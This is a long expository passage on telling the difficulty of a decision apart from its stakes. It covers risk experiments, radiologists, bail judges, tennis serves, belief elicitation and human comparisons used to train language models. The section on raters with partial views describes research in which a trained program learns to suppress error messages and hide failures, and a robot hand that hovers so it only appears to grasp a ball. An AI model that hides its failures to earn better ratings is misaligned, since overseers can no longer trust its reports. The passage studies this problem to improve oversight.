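Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025), in a comment on *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, reanalyzed its data and found that 75 percent of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Those who made no errors mostly valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21 percent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 more than a 90 percent chance of it. About 3 percent did so in earlier experiments.

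The critics think that some participants mistook mirrors for lotteries and others answered carelessly. Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose four in five people correctly value a mirror worth $2.50 at $2.50, and the rest pick a number at random between $0 and $25. The average answer will be $4.50, as if people overweighted a small probability. For a mirror worth $22.50, the average will be $20.50, as if they underweighted a large one. The median, or middle answer, will be almost exactly right in both cases.

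Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, showed that the pattern in mirrors disappears only if one excludes everyone who made an error on the comprehension questions and also uses the median. Among people who made no errors on the questions, the mean answers still showed the pattern, and lottery errors remained strongly correlated with mirror errors. Oprea also argues that the questions were meant to teach people, who had to keep trying until they answered correctly, and that errors became much rarer as people worked through them.

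The reply also points out that about 75 percent of wrong valuations erred in the direction prospect theory predicts, even among people who had made no errors on the questions. This doesn't rule out carelessness, because random answers would lean in the same direction at least as strongly. Someone who picks at random between $0 and $25 will overvalue a mirror worth $2.50 nine times in ten and one worth $6.25 three times in four. People who are careless about lotteries would probably also be careless about mirrors, which could produce the correlation.

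Experiments with simpler choices have given conflicting results. Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices about lotteries and mirrors. Data Colada describes another by George Wu, one of the critics, in which people treated the two very differently.

The largest test supports the critics. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, using both risky and riskless tasks. The researchers studied people's tendency to turn down small but favorable gambles, and a related tendency to switch between two gambles when the chance of winning each one shrinks by the same proportion. Some participants saw prominent reminders that the riskless tasks contained no risk. In other analyses, the researchers kept only the tasks that people had understood. Either way,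 both tendencies remained strong in risky choices and became much weaker in riskless ones.

Oprea studied different tendencies, so these results don't directly settle that dispute. They do suggest that much of people's caution about gambles depends on the presence of risk, but that doesn't make the caution a considered preference. Bernheim and colleagues also found that questions about people's understanding missed a substantial share of the objectively bad choices in the riskless tasks, so some risky choices may contain undetected mistakes.

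Simonsohn and Oprea disagree less than it may seem about what an observer should do. Both accept that measurement errors can look like distorted probability weighting. Whether the cause is a mental shortcut, a misread instruction or a random click, the observer would be wrong to treat every overpaid dollar as evidence of fear.

### Asking people how sure they are

Another approach is to ask people whether they doubt their own choice. Economists use the term cognitive uncertainty for a person's uncertainty about which decision is best for them, given their own preferences. *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (Enke and Graeber, 2026) describes a way to measure it, in which people state after each choice the percentage chance that they picked the option that is best for them. A comprehension question checks that they aren't giving the chance that a gamble will pay off.

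In work from 2023 onward, Enke, Graeber and others found that people with more cognitive uncertainty respond less to changes in things that should affect their decisions. Suppose an unsure person moves every valuation a fifth of the way toward $12.50, the middle of the scale. They will value a 10 percent chance of $25 at $4.50 instead of $2.50, and a 90 percent chance at $20.50 instead of $22.50. So a person who is unsure about everything can appear to love long shots and dislike good bets. A crowd in which one person in five answers at random would give the same valuations on average.

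Doubt can also make people cautious. De Clippel and colleagues (2024) found that disliking compound lotteries, whose prizes are further lotteries, is linked to disliking gambles with unknown odds mainly among people who find compound lotteries complex.

It is less clear what people mean when they say they are unsure. Bernheim and colleagues asked people to rate eight possible reasons for being unsure, and the most popular was that they couldn't know what they would receive. Others said that the options were almost equally good or that there was more than one right way to think about what they wanted. The researchers concluded that low confidence often doesn't mean people think they could have chosen better. They also found that people were less confident when they took small gambles than when they turned them down. If low confidence were treated as a sign of error, this would imply that taking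 the gambles was the mistake.

Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question. When participants gave not knowing the outcome as their main reason for doubt, they said in 74 percent of cases that this had made it hard to tell which option was best. In the other cases, they said they had been thinking only of what they would receive. This suggests that most people understood the original question. But participants had only two explanations to choose from, and people may not know why they felt unsure.

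Better evidence comes from giving people the same choice five times. Enke and Graeber looked at 948 choices between a gamble and a sure payment, all with similar expected values. People contradicted themselves more often when the gamble's possible payments were further apart, with a correlation of 0.53 between inconsistency and the logarithm of the variance. Risk itself apparently makes a choice harder. Enke and Graeber accept that cognitive uncertainty isn't a general test for mistakes, and suggest that it may reflect imperfect information instead.

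When the pharmacist says "I'm not sure," they may doubt the dose because it is hard to read. They could instead mean that the patient may not recover even with the right dose, or that a check is barely worth the trouble.

### When the payment changes the problem

Most of these experiments set the stakes in money, and the experimenter knows how much the money changed but not how much it mattered to the participants. A bonus of 13,000 shillings means more to a student with no savings than to one with rich parents. Missing a bonus also differs from harming a patient, because the student ends up no worse off. Even the losses in Oprea's experiment came out of money that participants had just received, and each person had only a 20 percent chance that any of their choices would count.

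Higher stakes can also change the difficulty of the problem by making people work harder. On the puzzles in Nairobi, the larger bonus cut the error rate from 62 to 52 percent. As a result, although the bonus rose a hundredfold, the average amount students lost through errors rose only about 84-fold (0.52 × 100 / 0.62). On the harder tasks, the error rate barely moved, so raising the bonus came closer to changing only the stakes.

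In gambles, by contrast, widening the gap between the best and worst payments raises the stakes but may also make the gamble harder to evaluate, as the inconsistent choices suggest. If people hesitate more over such a gamble, an experimenter can't be sure that the larger payments worried them.

Announcing the stakes later would partly solve this problem. The Nairobi students knew the size of the bonus before they saw the questions, so the bonus could affect how they thought about the questions. An experimenter could let pharmacists study a prescription, take it away, and only then announce the fine for an error and offer to sell them a check. The fine couldn't affect how carefully they had read, so a change in what they would pay for the check would be better evidence of how much the fine mattered to them. They might still search their memories harder when the fine was large, though.

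## Field records of expert decisions and surveys of expectations

Researchers who study doctors, judges and athletes at work have to rely on records. They can't run an experiment that changes the stakes by fining a random half of pharmacists, or the difficulty by typing out a random half of their prescriptions. To separate difficulty from stakes, they need to know more than what each person decided. They also need to know how the decisions turned out, what the person was trying to achieve, or what the person expected.

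### Skill and threshold

Suppose two doctors each read the chest X-rays of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. Each doctor sorts the X-rays into three piles:

| Pile | Skilled doctor: sick | Skilled doctor: healthy | Less skilled doctor: sick | Less skilled doctor: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like pneumonia | 70 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| Doubtful | 20 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Looks clear | 10 | 750 | 20 | 660 |

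Skill is how well the piles separate the sick from the healthy. The threshold is how suspicious an X-ray must look before the doctor diagnoses pneumonia. A strict doctor diagnoses only the first pile, and a lenient one diagnoses the first two:

| Doctor | Diagnosed | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, strict | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Skilled, lenient | 240 | 10 | 150 |
| Less skilled, strict | 140 | 50 | 90 |
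| Less skilled, lenient | 320 | 20 | 240 |

A doctor who starts diagnosing disease in more of the doubtful X-rays will miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms, because those X-rays come from both sick and healthy people. If two doctors are equally skilled, one can miss fewer cases only by raising more false alarms. A doctor who makes fewer mistakes of both kinds must therefore be more skilled.

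Skill measures how difficult the cases are for the doctor, but the threshold for diagnosis depends on both skill and stakes. By diagnosing the doubtful pile, the skilled doctor would find 20 more cases and raise 120 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed case is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. The less skilled doctor would find 30 more cases and raise 150 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed case is more than five times as bad. If both doctors consider a missed case 5.5 times as bad, only the less skilled one will diagnose the doubtful pile. An observer who assumed they were equally skilled would wrongly conclude that the less skilled doctor worried more about missing pneumonia.

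*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* measured skill and threshold separately for six examiners who looked for cancer in a salivary gland. Skill, measured as the gap between the typical evidence from malignant and benign cases relative to the noise, ranged from 0.83 to 2.52. The two least skilled examiners were the only ones who leaned toward calling cases malignant. They may have been making up for poor discrimination, as in the example, or more afraid of missing a cancer. Six examiners are too few to show a general pattern.

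### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied how radiologists in American veterans' hospitals diagnose pneumonia. They needed radiologists who saw similar patients. Within a hospital, patients who arrive at similar times go to whichever radiologist is available, so the assignment is close to random and each radiologist should see about the same share of patients with pneumonia.

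The researchers also needed to know who was really sick. If a radiologist found no pneumonia but the patient received that diagnosis within the next ten days, they counted a missed case. False alarms are harder to spot, because a patient who takes antibiotics for an illness they never had simply goes on being well. But they follow from the other numbers:

false alarms = diagnosed + missed − sick

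If two radiologists see the same number of sick patients, the difference in their false alarms is the difference in their diagnoses plus the difference in their missed cases. For the two lenient doctors in the table, this is 80 + 10, or 90. An observer can calculate this difference without knowing how many patients were sick.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, so they must have raised more false alarms too. Differences in how radiologists weighed missed cases against false alarms could not explain this, because if they differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more would miss fewer cases.

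Diagnosis rates varied widely among radiologists. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 percent. The researchers estimated that giving every radiologist the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39 percent and in missed cases by 78 percent. They also estimated that radiologists consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, which gives the less skilled ones a reason to diagnose more readily.

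The conclusion that skill varies requires only that assignment is close to random and that missed cases are equally likely to be discovered regardless of who read the X-ray. The percentages also depend on a model of the evidence radiologists see, and the estimates of radiologists' values assume that they know their own skill. A radiologist who overestimates their skill will set too strict a standard for diagnosis and will seem to care less about missed cases.

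A hospital could apply the same reasoning to pharmacists who receive similar prescriptions. If one rechecks more doses than another and still lets more errors through, greater caution can't fully explain the difference. That pharmacist must be worse at choosing which doses to check, or at checking them.

### Judges whose decisions no values can justify

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether the defendant will return to court. A judge who detains many people may expect more of them to miss court, or may consider a missed court date more serious. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks whether any values could justify a judge's decisions if the judge's predictions were accurate.

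Suppose a judge applies the same values to two groups of defendants, such as people of the same race and age with long and short criminal records. The judge should then use one threshold for both groups and release everyone whose risk of missing court is below it. This risk is based on everything the judge knows, including unrecorded impressions from the courtroom. In each group, the average risk must be at or below the threshold for those released and at or above it for those detained.

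Now suppose that 40 percent of the released defendants with long records miss court, while at most 25 percent of the detained defendants with short records would have done so. The first figure implies a threshold of at least 40 percent, and the second a threshold of at most 25 percent. No threshold satisfies both, so the judge must be making mistaken predictions. Releasing more people with short records and fewer with long ones would be an improvement whatever the judge's values.

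Nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have missed court, but New York's courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so outcomes under more lenient judges put an upper limit on how many would have. Suppose a strict judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants with short records, and 80 of them miss court. A lenient judge releases 970 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 100 miss court. If the other 30 would all have missed court too, the total would be 130. So at most 50 of the 200 people the strict judge detained would have missed court, or 25 percent.

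Rambachan shows that the test needs both this kind of limit on the missing outcomes and a restriction on the judge's values. If every recorded characteristic could affect those values, the judge could have a different threshold for each group of defendants, and even bizarre decisions might be justified. Without the limit on missing outcomes, the judge might somehow have known that every detained defendant would have missed court.

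Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report the results for the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013:

| Characteristics that may affect the judge's values | Judges who fail the test |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

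These figures include a correction for testing many judges at once. Without it, about half the judges fail. Rambachan's conclusion that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes is based on 25 judges, so it may describe as few as five people, though each judge heard at least 5,000 cases. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64 percent of the judges failed.

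The clearest mistakes all involved defendants whose predicted risk was in the top or bottom fifth. The judges didn't distinguish enough between these high-risk and low-risk defendants. For defendants in between, every judge's decisions were consistent with accurate predictions.

A judge who passes may still predict badly, because the test detects only mistakes that no permitted values could explain. Failing doesn't prove that a judge predicts badly either, since the judge may have values that the test left out. Rambachan and Ludwig point out that a judge may learn about a defendant's family in the courtroom. If some family circumstances made people more likely to miss court and also made the judge more reluctant to detain them, the judge could fail the test while predicting accurately.

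A judge's stakes may also include blame. Albright (2024) studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50 percent. The results are consistent with judges following the recommendation because it partly protects them from blame if the defendant is later arrested for a violent crime. If so, an observer who treated the recommendation only as information would wrongly conclude that the judges' beliefs about the defendants had changed, rather than their stakes.

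### Tennis players whose goal seems obvious

An observer seems to know a professional tennis player's goal in advance and can try to work out the player's beliefs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) studied whether players serve to the receiver's left, right or body. If one direction won more points, a good server would use it more often until the receiver adjusted, so all three directions should win equally often when both players choose well.

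Several earlier studies had found that serves to the left and right won about equally often. Anderson and colleagues also accounted for where the previous serves had gone, since a player may serve better to a spot they have just hit, and found significant differences in win rates between directions for nine of ten pairings of top players. They calculated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 percent by choosing better directions, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt. Small advantages on each point add up over a game, so a server who wins 55 percent of points instead of 50 wins about 62 percent of service games instead of half.

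The servers may have misjudged the odds, or known them and planned badly. To find out which, the researchers looked for the beliefs that would make each server's choices as sensible as possible. They tried three versions, in which the server planned for the current serve, the current point or the whole game. For seven of the ten pairings, the server in the best version planned no further than the current point. Given the inferred beliefs, the servers chose almost optimally, so Anderson and colleagues mainly blame mistaken beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses.

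This evidence about beliefs is indirect, because nobody asked the players what they thought. The model allowed for random slips, but the estimated slips were very small. A server who varies the direction without slips must think all the directions are about equally good. The researchers acknowledge that the fitting procedure distorted the estimated odds until the directions came out about equally good.

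The assumption that players care only about winning may also be wrong. *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition* (Dupuy, 2026) uses the same database to study how much risk players take when they serve. A risky serve is more likely to win the point outright but also more likely to miss, while a safe one tends to start a rally. Many players serve more safely than they would if they were only trying to win and chose perfectly. Dupuy assumes that they do choose perfectly and infers that they prefer winning a rally to winning with a single shot.

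Of 151 players, 119 seemed to have this preference, and for 76 of them it was statistically significant. Dupuy estimates that without it, players would win 0.4 percentage points more of their service points, which would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by $33,000. As evidence of the preference, Dupuy quotes players who talk about enjoying themselves and notes that top players spend about 90 percent of their practice on rallies. But they may practice rallies because rallies are hard, and a player who overestimated the risk of missing would also serve too safely.

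Anderson and colleagues explain weak choices by false beliefs, and Dupuy explains them by additional values. Both could be right, because they studied different choices. But Anderson and colleagues assumed the values and Dupuy assumed that players know the odds, so neither study could have shown that its own assumption was wrong.

### Asking people what they expect

The economist Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that researchers should ask people for their beliefs instead of assuming them. A teenager who leaves school early may think that more schooling would hardly raise their income, or may expect it to raise their income a lot but not care much about money. Records of who stays in school can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers usually assume that expectations are correct, which Manski found hard to accept when economists themselves disagree about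 how much schooling raises incomes.

Manski recommends asking people for the percent chance of an event. This would be enough to tell the two pharmacists apart. Each would pay 10 for a check, so dividing 10 by the chance of an error that each reports gives the loss from an error.

The method assumes that people have such probabilities in mind, report them honestly and use them to make decisions. Errors in small probabilities are a particular problem. If the heart-drug pharmacist rounds 1 percent up to 2, the observer will estimate the loss at 500 instead of 1,000. People also often round to multiples of five, and some who answer "50 percent" may mean only that they have no idea.

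Researchers often pay for accuracy to encourage careful answers. As the wife's insurance showed, such payments can distort reports if money is worth more in one state than in another. People who dislike risk may also shade their answers toward 50 percent. To remove the second problem, economists devised the binarized scoring rule, in which a better report raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. If someone reports a probability q for an event, their chance of winning is:

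- 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens;
- 1 − q² if it does not.

Suppose a person believes the event has a 20 percent chance of happening. An honest report gives an 84 percent overall chance of winning (0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.96). A report of 30 percent gives 83 percent, and a report of 50 percent gives 75 percent. Honesty gives the best chance of winning, but a small exaggeration lowers it only slightly. A report of 50 percent also gives the same chance of winning whether or not the event happens, which may appeal to someone who doesn't work out the overall chance.

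In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested this rule on events whose chances the participants knew. They told some participants in detail how their reports would affect their chances of winning, and told others only that honest reports would give them the best chance. The details made reports less accurate, mostly by pulling them toward 50 percent. In a separate test, people chose directly among the rule's combinations of winning chances, and most didn't choose the one that was best for them.

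If the bias raised the heart-drug pharmacist's reported chance of an error from 1 to 5 percent, an observer's estimate of the loss would fall from 1,000 to 200, and the observer would misread the payment as a sign of low stakes.

Another common scheme has a similar weakness. In some of the experiments that *Who is More Bayesian* reanalyzes, people reported the probability that a sample of balls came from cage A. In the usual form of the scheme, a computer then draws a random number from 0 to 100. When the number is below the reported probability, the person wins if the cage was A. Otherwise, they win with a probability equal to the number. An honest report always gives them the better of the two chances, but working this out is harder than saying which cage is more likely.

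Results from Danz and colleagues suggest that telling people that honesty is in their interest may work better than showing them the formula. Researchers can also ask without paying, but then other motives may influence the answer. For example, a pharmacist may not want to tell an employer that one dose in 20 could be wrong.

### Why people say "probably"

Most people express doubt in words, and a word such as "probably" reflects both how unsure they are and how bad a mistake would be for them. Suppose a doctor phones to ask what strength a pharmacist has read on a prescription. If the answer is wrong, the pharmacist will get more blame for an unhedged answer than for a hedged one. Let B be this extra blame, h the harm to the pharmacist from sounding unhelpful, and p the chance that the answer is wrong. The pharmacist should hedge when p × B is greater than h, which is the checking rule in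 another form.

Suppose h is 1 for both pharmacists, and B is 100 for the heart drug and 4 for the skin cream. The heart-drug pharmacist should hedge when the chance of an error is above 1 percent, and the skin-cream pharmacist when it is above 25 percent. The heart-drug pharmacist may say "probably 10" when 98 percent sure, while the skin-cream pharmacist says "10" when only 80 percent sure. A listener who judged their confidence by their words alone would wrongly conclude that the skin-cream pharmacist was more certain.

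Yes-or-no questions have the same defect. In a 1990 paper on surveys of people's intentions, Manski pointed out that a person can only answer with their best guess. Someone who says they will buy a car may think it slightly more likely than not, or may be nearly certain, depending on which wrong answer they would mind more.

People also hedge to spare the listener. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked people to imagine a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop a medical condition. People took the word to mean a higher probability when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia, apparently because they were more likely to hear it as a tactful way to break bad news. The study tested only how listeners interpret a hedge, and doctors may not mean it that way.

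An observer can learn more by checking how often an expert's hedged answers are right. If the heart-drug pharmacist says "probably" and is right 98 times in 100, the word was a poor sign that the questions were hard. The pharmacist may still have felt very unsure, or may have felt confident but feared blame. To find out which, the observer could ask for a percentage in private and promise that nobody will hold a wrong answer against the pharmacist, though this works only if the pharmacist believes the promise.

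## Human comparisons used to train language models

Companies that train language models on human judgments often show a rater two answers to the same question and record only which one the rater thinks is better. This vote doesn't show whether the choice was easy or how much it mattered, so a program that learns from it needs a rule for turning votes into values.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

A program called a reward model gives each answer a score. It relates scores to votes with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

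P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β set to 1. If A scores 2 more than B, the formula predicts that 88 percent of raters will prefer A.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The penalty for each vote is minus the logarithm of the probability the formula gave the chosen answer. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B. If A scores 2 more, the penalty is 0.13 for each vote for A and 2.13 for each vote for B, an average of 1.13. If the scores are equal, the penalty is 0.69 for every vote, which is the lowest possible average. Training therefore pushes the reward model to score the two answers as equally good.

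A second stage of training teaches the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model. Xing points out that it still keeps the same link between votes and rewards. It therefore treats an even split the same way.

### Close or hidden

Raters may split evenly because two answers are about equally good, or because few of them noticed a dangerous mistake in one. Xing describes both cases with one equation:

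log(P(A) / P(B)) = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

An answer's value here is the score a rater would give it after considering everything relevant. Attention is how strongly the difference in value affects the vote. It takes the place of β, as in the theory of rational inattention, and can vary from one comparison to the next. The default covers anything that sways votes regardless of value, such as the order of the answers or a preference for a certain format.

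Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A, so the logarithm of the odds is 0.4. All of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Default | Attention | Value of A minus value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better, and raters see this clearly | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A is much better, but raters barely notice | 0 | 0.04 | 10 |
| A is much worse but looks better | 1.4 | 0.1 | −10 |

Xing proves in one step that votes can't separate value, attention and default. For any values of the answers and any amounts of attention, the equation matches every vote share exactly if each default is set to the observed log odds minus attention times the gap in value. More votes of the same kind therefore can't rule out any values.

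If defaults are zero, the majority choice in each pair shows which answer is better, but not by how much. Any gap with the right sign is possible, because dividing the log odds by that gap gives an amount of attention that fits.

Raters may also have little reason to be careful when an answer matters most. A rater who earns the same for every comparison loses nothing by missing a wrong dose that could kill a patient. In the checking rule, L is the rater's own loss, which may be close to zero, and c may be an hour of work. Xing's derivation does not cover this problem because Xing assumes that raters apply the criterion the trainers intend.

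Low attention makes votes much less informative. Suppose an observer knows the raters' level of attention and has to work out, with at most a 5 percent chance of error, whether A is better than B by 1 or worse by 1. By Xing's formula, the observer needs at least 324 votes if attention is 0.1 and at least 32,400 if it is 0.01, and no number of votes is enough if it is zero.

A program that chooses which pairs of responses to show might look for pairs on which raters are evenly split, because under the Bradley–Terry formula, votes on those pairs give the most information about the gap between the two responses' scores. But if raters are evenly split because none of them can see the difference, their votes will be equivalent to coin tosses.

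### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Uneven attention can make the fitted ranking wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose A is long and technical, so raters take in little of it, while the difference between B and C is obvious. With no defaults, and with ε standing for a small number, the votes are:

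| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Share for the better answer if ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

No set of scores can match all three rows. If A is ahead of B by ε and B is ahead of C by 5ε, then A should be ahead of C by 6ε, but the votes put it ahead by only ε. The Bradley–Terry fit has to compromise. When vote shares are close to even and each pair gets the same number of votes, it chooses the scores that minimize the sum of squared errors. With C's score set to 0, that sum is:

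(A − B − ε)² + (A − ε)² + (B − 5ε)²

The minimum is at A = 8ε/3 and B = 10ε/3, so B ranks first even though it is the second-best answer. This happens because B beats C by a wide margin, while A beats C only narrowly. The approximation is less accurate when ε is 0.4, but the full Bradley–Terry fit still gives B a higher score, about 1.11 compared with about 0.98 for A. A language model trained on these scores would learn to write answers like B, although 60 percent of raters prefer A to B.

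If attention were the same for every pair, all the log odds would shrink in proportion and the ranking would stay the same. One can test this by adding up the log odds around any loop of comparisons, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A. The sum should be zero. If it isn't, no single set of scores can explain the votes.

Scores can pass the test without measuring value. If raters simply like short answers, each short answer gets a fixed bonus in every comparison. The log odds still add up correctly around every loop, and the reward model learns the bonus as part of the answer's value.

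### Loops in Chatbot Arena

Xing applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different language models. The data contained 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing removed ties, which were 31 percent of the total, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes. Xing analyzed the largest connected group that remained, which had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

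The cyclic share is the part of the variation in log odds that no set of scores can reproduce. It is 31 percent in the example with answers A, B and C, and was 4.2 percent in the Chatbot Arena votes. Some of that 4.2 percent is noise, because vote shares vary by chance. Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which the Bradley–Terry formula was exactly right, and their average cyclic share was 2.5 percent. Only 0.8 percent of the simulated sets had a cyclic share as large as that of the real votes (p = 0.008).

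The votes therefore depart slightly from what a single score for each model would predict, but attention may not be the cause. Xing acknowledges that pooling different questions and different voters can also produce loops. If coders prefer one model and poets another, votes on a pair judged mostly by coders will not be consistent with votes on a pair judged mostly by poets. The results also apply only to the pairs of models that the platform chose to compare. Counting a tie as half a win for each model weakened the result to p = 0.06.

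Xing also split the votes by type of question. The cyclic share for coding was 8.1 percent, compared with 4.5 percent expected from noise. For creative writing, the figures were 4.1 and 2.9 percent. There was no excess for mathematics. Xing says the attention account predicts this order because code is hard to evaluate. But mathematical answers can be hard to check too, and even the result for coding was not statistically significant (p = 0.088).

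### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may also miss something because it never appears on the screen. *When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who judge a program's work from incomplete records. In one example, the rater sees only a log from a program that installs drivers and may then try to install software that needs them. The program can run the second installation normally, so that the log records any failure, or it can suppress the error messages.

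Suppose a visible failure is 5 points worse than stopping after installing the drivers, and a hidden failure is 10 points worse, because nobody will know to fix it. If the log shows only that the drivers were installed, the program may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure. A trusting rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 30 percent will value this log at −3 and prefer it to a visible failure at −5. A reward model trained as if the rater saw everything will score hidden failures above visible ones, and the program will learn to hide its failures.

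A suspicious rater causes a different problem. If the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 60 percent, the same log is worth −6. The program will no longer hide failures, but it will also attempt the second installation when success is so unlikely that stopping after the drivers would be best. This happens because the rater now prefers a visible failure to a log that doesn't mention the second installation. In both cases, the rater's votes reflect what the rater believes happened as well as what the rater wants.

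Lang and colleagues propose building the rater's beliefs into the formula by replacing the true value of what the program did with its expected value across everything the rater thinks may have happened. With access to those beliefs, a learning program can sometimes infer the rater's values from the votes.

In another example, a program installs the language Python and may then try to install an add-on, but the log records the add-on only if its installation fails. A log that lists only Python may therefore mean that the add-on works or that the program never tried to install it. Other logs give the loss from a failed installation compared with doing nothing. Adding that loss back to the value of a log with Python and a failed add-on gives the value of installing Python and stopping. If that value is 0, and the rater values the ambiguous log at 2 and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that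 the add-on works, a working add-on must be worth 5 (0.4 × 5 = 2).

The driver example remains partly ambiguous because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program suppressed error messages. Votes therefore show only the average value of the two cases. If the rater thinks the cases are equally likely and values the log at 5, each case may be worth 5, but success with messages shown could also be worth −90 and success with messages suppressed 100. A program that inferred the second pair of values would suppress every error message.

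Lang and colleagues prove that such ambiguity arises exactly when an alternative set of values differs from the true one by an amount that averages to zero, under the rater's beliefs, for every log the rater could see. When there is no such alternative, sufficiently small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But Lang and colleagues leave open how to specify those beliefs, which someone still has to do.

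*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the task more realistic by assuming that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball, since nobody assigns probabilities to every possible sequence of events. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera, and raters approved because it appeared to have grasped the ball. If the learning program accounted for the raters' mistaken belief, it could attribute their approval to grasping instead of hovering.

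In this model, how strongly the rater believes each feature is present is multiplied by how much the rater likes it, and the rating is the sum of these products. If the rater's beliefs don't vary enough, the ratings can't show how much the rater likes each feature. Suppose a rater assumes that every fluent answer is accurate and every clumsy one is wrong. The ratings then show only how much the rater likes fluency and accuracy together, though the rater may care about just one of them. A rating of an answer that the rater knows is fluent but false would separate the two.

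Lang and Forré show that a model of the rater's beliefs can be useful without being exact, as long as it can represent every set of values and ratings that fits the true beliefs. Their preliminary proposal is to build such models from the internal representations of large AI models. Both papers are theoretical, so it is unknown how well anyone could model a real rater's beliefs.

### Adding response times

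Votes reveal little about how strong a strong preference is, because someone who strongly prefers an option nearly always picks it. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of shoppers who skip almost every product an online store recommends. The store can't tell from the skips alone which products the shoppers dislike most, but shoppers may skip those faster.

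The method uses the shortcut from the drift-diffusion model, in which the average choice divided by the average decision time equals the drift rate divided by the boundary. With a boundary of 2, people with drift rates of 2 and 4 both choose the same option more than 99.9 percent of the time, but the first takes 1 second on average and the second takes half a second. Li and colleagues found that decision times help mainly when preferences are strong, and add little information beyond the choices when preferences are weak.

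However, the drift rate divided by the boundary depends on the rater's caution as well as the strength of the preference. If two raters have the same drift rate but one requires twice as much evidence, the method will estimate that the careful rater's preference is half as strong. This doesn't affect the ranking of options for one person whose caution stays the same. But if a rater slows down for medical questions because mistakes there are dangerous, the method will underestimate how much the rater cares about them.

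Later methods deal with other weaknesses. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, address the fact that most pairs of answers get too few votes to measure an average time, so the program has to predict it. With the boundary set to 1, a simple method would look for the score gap that minimizes:

(choice − score gap × predicted time)²

Here the choice is 1 or −1. If the predicted time is 10 percent too low, the estimated gap will be about 11 percent too high. Sawarni and colleagues add a correction based on a rough first estimate of the gap:

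(choice − (actual time − predicted time) × rough gap − score gap × predicted time)²

If the prediction is too low, actual times exceed it on average, and the correction makes up most of the difference. If the predicted time is 10 percent too low and the rough gap is 10 percent too high, the final estimate is about 1 percent too low. Sawarni and colleagues also prove that as rewards get larger, the error from using votes alone grows exponentially, while the error of their method grows much more slowly. They assume that everyone shares one reward function and one boundary.

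*ResponseRank* makes weaker assumptions. It uses only the order of response times, and only within groups such as one rater's votes. If a rater took 2 seconds to choose for one pair and 5 seconds for another, the program learns a larger gap between the options in the first pair. A rater who is always slow therefore doesn't distort what the program learns, but one who is slow on certain kinds of question still does.

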